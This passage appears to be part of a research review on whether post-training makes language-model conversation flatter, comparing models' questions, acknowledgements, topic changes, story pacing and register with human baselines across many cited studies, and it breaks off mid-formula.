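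However, differences between conversations can produce the same gap. Suppose half of a model's users want advice and get it in 90% of turns, while the other half want to talk and get advice in 10% of turns. Within each conversation, the turns are independent. When a researcher pools the conversations, advice follows advice 82% of the time and follows a turn without advice only 18% of the time, because the model has adapted to what its users want. Shuffling the turns within each conversation, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of sentence complexity, would give a baseline that accounts for differences between conversations.

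Repeating a tactic also doesn't always make a conversation flat. In one human conversation, the person seeking support is exhausted after a promotion. Over five successive turns, the supporter asks how long this has been going on, what about the job is causing it, which parts of the job are still enjoyable, whether home life is affecting things, and whether the person has talked to their boss or partner. The stickiness of questions here is 1, but each question is about a different part of the problem. The smaller Qwen model's reply at the next point in the conversation contained "You're not alone in this" twice.

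Some evidence suggests that users dislike repeated tactics. In the 69 model conversations that users rated afterwards, higher stickiness went with less willingness to use the assistant again (a correlation of −0.29). But this was the only significant correlation of the eight that Zhan and colleagues tested, and they didn't control for turn length.

### Three uses of a question

The same study found that models asked questions in 25–34% of turns, compared with 42% for people. A count of questions combines at least three kinds of behaviour that matter for flatness in different ways. Suppose a user writes, "Help me plan my father's 70th birthday dinner."

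- An assistant might ask how many guests are coming. This is a request for missing information, and it helps the assistant do the task the user has already set.
- It might ask whether any of his old colleagues would enjoy telling a story about him. This opens a new direction, because the user had mentioned only a dinner.
- It might end its reply by offering to write a shopping list, and then end the next six replies with similar offers. This raises the number of questions but makes the turns more alike.

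Most of the research is about missing information. We can learn from it how often models check what a user means, but much less about whether they ever take the conversation in a new direction.

### Questions and acknowledgements in matched contexts

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides the early controlled evidence. It studies three acts that help build common ground, the knowledge that two speakers share and can rely on. A clarification checks the meaning of something already said, a follow-up asks for more information about it, and an acknowledgement signals understanding. In one example, a person leaving for a new job is sad because their friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter asked, "Are you happy about the new position?" GPT-3.5 expressed understanding and went straight to reassurance.

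The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For every turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model turns, with an average F1 of 0.89 on a test set. The table shows the percentage of turns with each act, first for GPT-3.5 and then for people.

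| Conversations | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8 / 27.9 | 1.1 / 12.9 | 0 / 3.1 |
| English lessons | 11.6 / 12.0 | 5.7 / 16.6 | 0.6 / 3.8 |
| Persuasion | 1.7 / 8.2 | 1.8 / 6.1 | 0 / 0.3 |

GPT-3.5 used all three acts less than people did, although in the lessons it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to how Shaikh and colleagues defined them. A turn counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so "I understand" followed by four sentences of advice did not qualify. A model that writes long turns will rarely meet this definition.

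The researchers also measured whether the model used the acts in the same places as people, with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the two agree about whether to use an act, and p_e is the agreement that their overall rates would produce by chance. If a person and a model each asked follow-up questions in 28% of turns, independently of each other, they would still agree on about 60% of turns, mostly because neither asked, and κ would be 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. In the emotional-support conversations, κ for follow-ups was 0.12 between GPT-3.5 and people, and 0.36 between two mental health professionals who each wrote the next turn for the same 50 contexts. So even people often disagree about when to ask.

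Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and show more empathy raised its follow-ups from 10.8% to 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate. Its κ on follow-ups also rose, from 0.12 to 0.26, but its few clarifications were misplaced slightly more often than chance would predict. It is therefore easier to prompt a model to ask more often than to ask at the right time.

### Effects of instruction tuning and preference optimisation

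To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B themselves. They instruction-tuned it on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and saved ten checkpoints. Agreement with people did not change consistently over these checkpoints. They then applied DPO to the checkpoint with the best agreement, using UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between responses that models had written and rated.

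| Emotional support | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral after instruction tuning | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Change in κ from DPO | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.12 → 0.10 |

DPO reduced follow-up questions but made acknowledgements much more common, which conflicts with the paper's general statement that preference optimisation reduces grounding acts. Agreement fell more consistently, with κ decreasing over the ten DPO checkpoints for all three acts (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89). The final differences are small compared with their margins of error. Some decline was also likely because training started from the best of ten checkpoints, and part of that checkpoint's good score was probably luck. However, luck wouldn't explain a steady downward trend.

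This experiment has no results for the base model, but an appendix to the paper reports base-model results for another family, Archangel. Other researchers made the Archangel models by training the first Llama 7B on human feedback. The family includes the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and two versions with further preference optimisation, one by DPO and one by PPO, an algorithm for classic RLHF.

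| Emotional support | People | Base | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups | 27.9% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Clarifications | 3.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| κ on follow-ups | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| κ on acknowledgements | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a direct answer on questions. Instruction tuning hardly changed the rate of follow-up questions, and preference optimisation (DPO) cut it by about a fifth to a quarter. The DPO version's rate was 17 percentage points below people's, but about 12 points of that gap already existed in the base model. Every version used acknowledgements at least as often as people did. These results come from one small model from 2023, and the paper gives no margins of error.

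The preference data may explain the drop in questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Raters judge single replies, so they see that a question delays the answer but not how the question might improve it. The figures don't prove that raters disliked the questions themselves, since responses with questions may have been worse in other ways.

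Post-training doesn't always make questions rare. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI trained with an older procedure than its chat models, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of the emotional-support turns, slightly more often than people did. GPT-4 asked them in 12.3%. The details of post-training evidently have a large effect.

### Questions in real chats

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled similar acts in conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat, in which real users talk to OpenAI's models, and from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. They report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

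Those ratios compare assistants with their own users, not with people doing the same job. Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6%, but the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also did so in only 2%. The follow-up ratio also partly reflects the two roles, because the study counts requests such as "Can you make it longer?", which the person who wants something naturally makes more often. MultiWOZ users followed up 1.7 times as often as their human assistants, compared with 15.6 times as often in the chats with models. This suggests a real shortage of follow-ups by models, though booking a restaurant is a narrower task than most of what people ask chatbots to do.

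Model and human assistants differed most clearly in how much they said. The researchers labelled 45% of the models' turns as "overresponses", which contain more than the user reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. Users of the models also had to correct misunderstandings in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. The models seem to have covered several possible meanings instead of asking which one the user intended.

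Misunderstandings also tended to occur together. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start and 0.30 after another such turn. One failure may lead to the next, but the pattern would also appear if some tasks were much harder than others. For the same reason, pooling conversations can exaggerate the tendency of advice to follow advice.

Shaikh and colleagues turned these results into a benchmark, RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Depending on the message, a good reply asks a follow-up question, asks for clarification, or does neither. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models tested averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was needed.

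RIFTS probably exaggerates the failure. Its correct answers depend on a model that predicts how the user will continue from the opening message alone, and those predictions are only moderately better than chance (0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but a direct answer is sensible and most people would probably prefer it to a question.

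### Missing information in 2026

A newer benchmark, VagueBench, provides firmer grounds for deciding when a model should ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built it by removing information from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. For example, one complete request is to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version keeps the details but gives the task only as "Work on this article". The "fully vague" version is "Help me work on this article". The test set has 250 requests in all three versions. A simulated user knows the complete request and reveals a missing item only if the model asks about it.

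The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question and not an answer.

| Model | Intent-vague requests | Fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Models have therefore tended to answer first across several generations, and larger models do so nearly as much as small ones. A direct answer is sometimes reasonable. Someone who sends an article and mentions five bullet points almost certainly wants a summary, so a model can reasonably guess the missing verb. Direct answers to fully vague requests are harder to defend, since "Help me work on this article" could mean translating, shortening or correcting it. In the tests that split instructions into pieces, Laban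 and colleagues also found that models often attempted a full answer too early.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to post-training, which they think suppresses an ability the models already have. As evidence, they report that Qwen 3.5 27B asked questions on 47.2% of fully vague requests when a prompt encouraged it to, up from 2.0%. But with the same prompt, the model also asked questions on 42.8% of complete requests, where nothing was missing, so the prompt mostly made it ask more often whether or not it needed to. Their training method, DialogGRPO, did much better, with questions on 91.2% of fully vague requests and 5.2% of complete ones. The study includes no base model, so the role of post-training remains a hypothesis here, supported mainly by the older Llama results.

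It also matters what a model asks about. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions about something the user has said from questions about something the user never mentioned. The researchers used professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as medicine and law, and hid the expert's procedure and the required format. Models could ask a simulated expert up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. Ordinary models mostly asked about what was already in the prompt, or asked generic questions that added little.

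Training on examples of good questions didn't always help. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic conversations full of such questions, its score fell from 0.51 to 0.47, where 1 means the document met every requirement. Training on questions from transcripts of real meetings raised the score to 0.57.

Knowing when to stop asking questions is a separate skill from asking useful ones. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), which covers image-based tasks with some details withheld, reports that training made models' questions much more useful. But when the trained models could decide how many questions to ask, they asked too few. Compared with a fixed allowance of one question per missing detail, a model trained with patient simulated users got 1.9 fewer answers on average, and one trained with simulated users who might give up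 early got 4.8 fewer.

A model's role also affects how many questions it asks. *TeachLM* (2025) compares human students with an assistant model playing a student. In conversations with GPT-4, the model asked 1.91 questions per turn, while human students asked about 0.44 with GPT-4 and 1.11 with a human tutor. The model's turns were almost three times as long as the students', so it asked fewer questions per word than students did with a human tutor. Even so, a post-trained model can ask plenty of questions when its role calls for them.

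### Opening a topic

These question rates don't measure how often a model starts a new topic. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) classifies a turn as an initiative act if it introduces a new topic, whether by a question or a statement, and as a responsive act if it continues an existing one, as acknowledgements, answers and follow-up questions do. The supporter who asked "Are you happy about the new position?" was listening well, but by this definition was not taking the initiative.

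*Bowling with ChatGPT* comes closer to measuring who directs a conversation. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them, which produced about 825,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. GPT-4o labelled whether each reply ended with a follow-up question or a request for information, and whether the user went along with it. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 75% of turns.

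Assistants do try to steer conversations. ChatGPT proposed a direction in about 43% of turns and proposed nothing in the other 57.1%. Users followed more than two-fifths of its proposals (18.3% of all turns) and ignored the rest (24.6%).

The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o in 2024. Some of this rise could come from longer conversations. Karnam and colleagues report that conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion became longer over the period. If users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, independently each time, they would follow at least one in 33% of two-turn conversations and 87% of ten-turn conversations. The rate per turn would be a better measure of change.

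The result may be compatible with VagueBench, where models almost never asked, because VagueBench records only whether a model asks before it answers. If a reply guesses what the user wants, answers at length and then asks "Would you like me to make it shorter?", VagueBench counts it as an answer and the ChatGPT study counts it as an attempt at steering. Many assistants probably behave this way, and questions that come after the answer do little to prevent misunderstandings.

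The ChatGPT measure also combines all three uses of a question. It counts asking for the user's budget, suggesting a different holiday altogether and offering to make a table as steering, so it can't show how often ChatGPT opened a topic that the user would not have reached alone.

A product can also open topics through a separate component, without changing how its model behaves in conversation. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes opening messages based on each user's interests. In tests lasting more than a month on a very large chatbot service, it led more users to start a conversation and made them more active afterwards. This kind of initiative affects only how a conversation begins.

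### Formulaic closing offers

Closing offers are the form of initiative most likely to make a conversation flatter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the parts of a refusal, distinguishes alternatives the model only offers from those it carries out in the same reply. "If you have any other questions, feel free to ask" is only an offer, and adds nothing unless the user responds. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) treats some closings as harmful, so more initiative is not always better for the user. Its instructions for a model judge cover any tactic that prolongs a conversation beyond what the user asked for, including "Let's do it again soon!" and unfinished threads that give the user a reason to return.

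There are few figures on how common such offers are. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found "soft follow-up offers" in 4.3% of GPT-5.4's answers to 383 prompts about buying things. This is far below the 43% of turns in the ChatGPT histories, but that figure includes every kind of closing question, while the 4.3% comes from searching for a limited list of phrases in answers to one kind of prompt.

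Neither figure shows whether an assistant keeps making the same offer in one conversation, which is what matters for flatness. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building customer-service agents, has a rule that could be adapted to test this. It penalises an agent that begins more than one reply with the same phrase, even if the details differ, so "I found the tablet order" and "I found the sneaker order" count as a repetition. Applied to closings, such a rule would catch an assistant that always wrote "Would you like me to…", but not one that reworded the same offer each time. Catching that would require labels for what each closing does. Zhan and colleagues' classifiers already label offers of help, so researchers could measure the stickiness of those offers, provided that they compared it with the rate expected by chance.

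## How topics develop and change

In simulated meetings and debates, models stray from the topic less often than people do, but the gap depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Four recent studies of topics in dialogue compare post-trained models with people but include no base model, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training. The clearest evidence about that effect comes from short stories, where a model moves between subjects in more even steps after instruction tuning and DPO.

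### How often people digress

Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) provide a human baseline in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to label ten kinds of behaviour in 300 30-turn excerpts from real meetings and debates. One kind is going off topic, such as telling an unrelated personal story during a project meeting. Moving to the next agenda item in an orderly way probably wouldn't count, so the figures measure digressions rather than all changes of topic.

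GPT-4.1 then wrote its own version of the same 30 turns, playing all the participants. It worked from the preceding 30 turns, a summary of the conversation before that, and a description of the participants. The table shows the average number of off-topic turns per 30 turns. The last column is for a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers fine-tuned on human conversations.

| Conversations | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
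|---|---|---|---|
| Academic meetings | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Product design meetings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Government committees | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| A government commission (NCPC) | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Debates (SIM) | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Debates (IQ2) | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

On average, people digressed about once every 38 turns. The rate ranged from once every 14 turns in the SIM debates to once every 750 in government committees, so no single figure can serve as the human norm.

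GPT-4.1 digressed about a third as often as people did, but two-thirds of that gap comes from the SIM debates. In product design meetings, the rates were almost the same. The labels are also imprecise. Per conversation, o4-mini's counts of off-topic turns had a correlation of 0.48 with human annotators' counts, and the annotators agreed with one another no better (0.42).

People rarely digressed when talking to a chatbot. In 25 long conversations that users had shared publicly, Kamoi and colleagues found an average of 0.16 off-topic user turns per 30-turn stretch, or four in total. GPT-4.1 produced none when it played the users.

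A model that seldom digresses can still cover plenty of topics. In one product design meeting, GPT-4.1's simulated version covered several topics in 30 turns without digressing and ended the meeting, while the people progressed more slowly. This is only one example, but it shows why counting digressions isn't enough to measure topic development.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on human dialogue

Kamoi and colleagues tried two ways of making the simulations more like human conversation. First, they listed the ten behaviours in the prompt and asked the model to reproduce each one as often as it occurred in the preceding turns. With GPT-4.1 writing one turn per call, almost all of the behaviours became much more common than in human conversation. The judge's score for consistency fell from 8.2 to 1.3 out of 10, while human conversations scored 5.2.

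When GPT-4.1 wrote all 30 turns in a single call, the same prompt lowered the score only from 9.5 to 9.3. GPT-5.1, writing one turn at a time, scored 4.6, close to the human level, but its speakers misunderstood one another unnaturally often. Prompts can therefore make a simulated conversation less orderly, but they don't give good control over how this happens.

The second approach was to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on 1,450 stretches of human conversation. Writing one turn at a time, the fine-tuned model got almost the same overall scores as people, with 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness (people scored 5.2 and 5.7). The individual behaviours were still quite different:

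| Per 30 turns | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Fine-tuning made the model's simulated speakers vaguer, as people often are. It hardly changed how often they digressed, and it more than tripled their repetition. In one simulated meeting, the participants did little but agree with each other, saying things like "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay". A setting that discourages the model from reusing recent words only somewhat reduced the repetition.

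It isn't clear why this happened. Unfamiliar material can't be the whole explanation, because neither the academic meetings nor the NCPC meetings were in the training data, yet the fine-tuned model repeated itself nine times per 30 turns in the academic meetings and only 1.6 times in the NCPC meetings. The repetition may also come from the many short acknowledgements in meeting transcripts, since a model that has learned to write them may keep answering one with another.

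Training on a modest amount of human dialogue didn't restore human-like topic changes in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already post-trained. The experiment didn't test how a base model would respond to the same training.

### Staying close to earlier turns

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much group chats repeat themselves. They ran 4,400 chats with eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each chat had 2 to 32 participants, all played by the same model and each given a social role. The topics included debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance, and sets of keywords, such as "Telephone, Google, Human".

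For comparison, the researchers used two collections of chats between pairs of paid online workers. In PersonaChat, each person plays an assigned character. In TopicalChat, each pair discusses articles and facts they were given to read.

The researchers compared the embedding of each turn with those of the turn before it and the same speaker's previous turn. For all eight models, both similarities were higher in the model chats than in the human ones. The paper plots these scores without listing them, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. Debate questions produced the most similar turns, and the TopicalChat keywords produced the least similar.

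A second measure shows how long a subject lasts. A program called KeyBERT picks out the keywords in each turn t and gives each keyword k an importance w_t(k), which is 0 if the word is absent. The persistence of a keyword in a chat of T turns is its average importance:

W(k) = (1/T) Σ w_t(k)

In a 30-turn chat, a keyword with an importance of 0.6 wherever it appears has a persistence of 0.2 if it appears in ten turns and 0.02 if it appears in one. Keywords introduced in the first seven turns persisted more in model chats than in human ones. In one example, somebody mentions a park in the first turn, and the participants then discuss picnics and relaxing there but never suggest another place.

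Differences in chat length probably don't explain this result. The human chats averaged about 15 turns in PersonaChat and 22 in TopicalChat, while most of the model chats could run to 30 or more. Because the formula divides by T, a word that appears once scores higher in a shorter chat, which would raise the human scores.

The instructions are a bigger problem because the prompt repeated the topic at every turn and told the participant to stay silent if its contribution would be "repetitive, irrelevant", or if the topic seemed to be finished. This gave the models a reason to stay on topic that the people in PersonaChat did not have. TopicalChat is a fairer comparison because its speakers also had assigned material. However, the models' turns were still more alike than people's, even though the prompt discouraged repetition.

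Bian and colleagues also found that turns became more similar to one another over the first 30 turns, as often happens in long conversations between two models. The paper shows this trend only for models, so it's unclear whether the human chats also became more repetitive.

OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, the two reasoning models in the study, retained keywords from the first turn less than the other models. Developers train reasoning models with additional reinforcement learning, so more post-training doesn't always make a model stay closer to the opening topic. But these models differ from the others in several ways, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of the additional training.

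The researchers looked for a cause in two preference datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback. In both, highly rated responses were closer in meaning to their prompts than poorly rated ones were. Training on such data could teach a model to stay close to what the user has just said. But a good answer has to address the question, so the same pattern would appear even if raters didn't mind digressions.

### Evidence of greater variety in models

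*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* compared people leading design meetings with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found opposite results on topic movement depending on the measure. People moved further from the preceding turns on the embedding measure, but Llama moved further on a measure based on a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. The median distance between the topics of a reply and those of its context was 0.744 for Llama and 0.540 for people. A third measure, based on weighted word counts, showed no difference.

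The topic-model result held when the researchers used between 5 and 30 topics instead of 15, and when they used only the 73 pairs of turns with similar lengths. Still, two features of the study's design could have produced it. The contexts are transcripts of people talking, so if the topic model learned a group of words typical of Llama's prose, every reply by Llama would look like a change of topic. The researchers also selected only human turns that contained design vocabulary, which would leave out many digressions. And because Llama wrote only one reply per context, the results don't show how a whole meeting would develop.

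*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) found that simulated discussions can resemble human ones in their overall mix of dialogue acts. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B played 1,238 people from around the world in 3,895 discussions, which averaged about ten turns. The researchers counted how often each of 11 dialogue acts occurred in each discussion, then measured how similar the mix was between discussions. All three models' similarity scores overlapped substantially with those for OUMdials, a collection of human discussions on comparable topics.

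The models' content was also more varied than people's by one measure. When Atif and colleagues averaged the embeddings of everything each participant said, the mean similarity between two people was 0.73, but between simulated participants it was below 0.6 with every model. Some of this variety came from the set-up, which spread the participants over 15 topics and gave them five aspects of each to discuss. Among discussions of the same topic, GPT-4o's content was about as uniform as people's (both above 0.75), while Gemma's was more varied (0.63).

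These results make it less likely that simulated discussions all follow one template, but they concern differences between discussions, not how a single discussion develops. A profile of dialogue acts ignores their order. Five questions followed by five answers give the same profile as five alternating questions and answers, although the two conversations would develop very differently.

### Topic jumps in stories at each stage of training

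Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured movement between topics at every stage of post-training. They used four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model: the base model and the versions after instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. Each version continued 3,353 human-written short stories, of which 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops where people wrote to a prompt, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

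The researchers cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had each model version write five continuations from every point. They measured the distances between the embeddings of successive sentences and calculated the coefficient of variation of these distances, which is higher when they are less even.

| Stories | People | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
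| *The New Yorker* | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Writing workshops | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| StoryStar | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's jumps were 8% less uneven than people's. The gap grew to 15% after instruction tuning and 22% after DPO. On the other two collections, the base model's jumps were at least as uneven as people's, so the whole gap appeared during post-training. DPO made the jumps more even on two collections and had no clear effect on the third, while RLVR had almost no effect.

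On the *New Yorker* stories, the post-trained model's average jump was slightly larger than people's (1.167, against 1.133), so it didn't stay on one subject for longer than they did. The flattening appears instead in the standard deviation, which was smaller for the model (0.095, against 0.117).

To check whether this reflects the order of a story's sentences or just which sentences it contains, Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each continuation 200 times and measured the jumps again. Shuffling lowered the coefficient by 0.023 for the human *New Yorker* stories and by only 0.005 for the final model's stories. Once shuffled, the human stories were about as even (0.081) as the model's stories in their original order. Most of the extra unevenness in human stories therefore comes from how the writers arranged their sentences.

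### How much of the gap comes from the base model

Most of the 8% gap at the base model seems to be due to the set-up, so the gap is only weak evidence that some of the flattening comes before post-training. The base model received only the story so far, while the later versions also received a chat template and an instruction to continue the story to its conclusion, in the same style and at about a given length. When Li and colleagues gave the base model this instruction as plain text, its coefficient on the *New Yorker* stories rose from 0.093 to 0.100, nearly the same as people's in that comparison (0.101).

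The gap also depended on where the story was cut off. At the 40% point, the base model scored 0.106 and people scored 0.107, but at the 90% point they scored 0.075 and 0.100. The base model's continuations of these stories averaged 12 sentences, while the human ones averaged 56. The latest cuts left the shortest endings to write, so the base model's scores there come from very few jumps.

The plain-text instruction also gives a better estimate of what instruction tuning did. The instruction-tuned version's jumps were 14% to 18% less uneven on the three collections than those of the base model with this instruction. Only the instruction-tuned version had a chat template, so the template could account for some of the difference. DPO's effect is easier to interpret because the versions before and after it received the same format.

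On the *New Yorker* stories, post-training had its largest effect when the model had the most left to write. When the model continued a story from the 40% point, the coefficient fell from 0.106 in the base model to 0.083 in the final one. When it continued from the 90% point, the coefficient rose slightly, from 0.075 to 0.078. If this pattern carried over to dialogue, short tests would understate how much post-training flattens long conversations. It may not carry over, because writing a long passage in one go is different from taking many turns.

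Li and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in three models besides Olmo. On the same collections, the coefficient was lower for the instruction-tuned version than for the base version in all nine comparisons. The drop was about 20% for Llama 3.1 8B, 4% to 11% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 1% to 5% for Gemma 3 12B.

Post-training also made the stories calmer. A classifier labelled 41% of the sentences in the human *New Yorker* continuations as expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 79% for the base model and 21% for the final one. The base model was therefore too dramatic, and post-training overcorrected. The final model's share also varied less across the three collections, from 17% to 21%, while the human share ranged from 23% to 41%.

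### From stories to dialogue

A story has one writer, who controls every jump, but in a conversation the user changes the subject too. A model that follows the user will make uneven jumps without taking any initiative. The sudden shifts that suit a *New Yorker* story would often be unwelcome from an assistant. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the more even stories seemed flat, and they make no claim about quality.

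They also didn't test writing over several turns. They expect that the effect could be larger in that setting, because the human-written opening of each story in their tests gave the model a tone and topic to follow. This is plausible, but a user's messages could guide the model in the same way throughout a conversation.

To run the same test on dialogue, researchers could have a base model and its post-trained version each play one side of many long conversations, with the same plain-text instruction. They would need to measure the jumps between each speaker's own successive turns, because a user's changes of subject could otherwise hide an even pace in the model's turns. Each speaker in a 30-turn conversation has only 15 turns, which gives 14 jumps, so researchers would need much longer conversations or many of them to get a reliable estimate.

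## Style and register across situations

A register is the variety of language people use in a particular situation, such as a text message, a news report or a scientific paper. Post-training moves a model's writing towards a dense style with many nouns, even when the model is continuing a casual text. There is less evidence that post-training makes different registers resemble one another, and very little about what happens to register during a long conversation.

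### Multidimensional analysis

The standard way to measure register is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. A program counts grammatical features in each text, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "cancellation"). Factor analysis then finds groups of features that tend to rise and fall together. Biber counted 67 features across 23 registers and found six groups, which he called dimensions. The best-known dimension runs from "involved" language, typical of conversation, to "informational" language, typical of official documents.

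This invented example uses only two features for each of two dimensions from *Evaluating chatbot authenticity in simulations of spoken interaction*, which analyses a large collection of British English. The table gives standard scores, the number of standard deviations a text is above or below the average.

| Text | Contractions | Nominalisations | Past tense | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat between friends | +2.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
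| Chapter of a novel | +0.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Official report | −1.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Contractions make a text more involved and nominalisations make it less so, so the first dimension is contractions minus nominalisations. The chat scores 3.0, the novel 1.5 and the report −3.0. The second dimension, from narrative to descriptive, is past tense minus adjectives. The novel scores 2.0, the chat 0.5 and the report −1.5.

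Suppose a model writes all three kinds of text and scores 1.0, −0.5 and −5.0 on the first dimension. Every text has moved two points towards the informational end, but the chat and the report are still six points apart, so this is a shift of register. If the model scored −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0 instead, the chat and the report would be only one point apart, which is a narrowing of register. Only a narrowing means that the model writes similarly in different situations, though a shift can make an assistant sound stiff.

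The average score can stay the same even when the scores become less varied. The three human texts average 0.5, so a model that gave every text a score of 0.5 would show no average shift, even though it had lost all the differences between them.

### Base and post-trained Llama at two sizes

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters to separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of model size. It also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, had it write 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the next 500 words of the original. All six models gave usable output for 8,290 of the texts.

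The instruction-tuned models used present participle clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. The base models' rates were much closer to people's.

Model size affected style far less than instruction tuning did. A classifier trained on grammatical features to identify which of the six models, or a person, had written a text was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused the larger and smaller versions of the same kind of model. A simpler classifier, which could only add up each feature's separate effect, identified the instruction-tuned models' texts almost every time but was right only about 75% of the time for the base models. This suggests that base models use most features at roughly human rates but combine them in unusual ways.

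This is good evidence that post-training causes a shift. It doesn't show which stage is responsible, because Meta, Llama's developer, also used preference optimisation on the instruction-tuned versions. Reinhart and colleagues go further, concluding that models don't vary their language with context as people do, which would be a narrowing. The main results pool all six kinds of text, so they support that conclusion only indirectly. For example, "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts. The word would be out of place in most news reports, but the figure doesn't show how many of those texts were fiction.

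### The stylistic-variation benchmark

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied a similar method to 16 models and two collections of texts, BE21 for British English and Koditex for Czech. Each model continued the first 500 words of a text. For each dimension d, the benchmark score is

b_d = mean(v_orig2 − v_model) / SE(v_orig2 − v_orig1)

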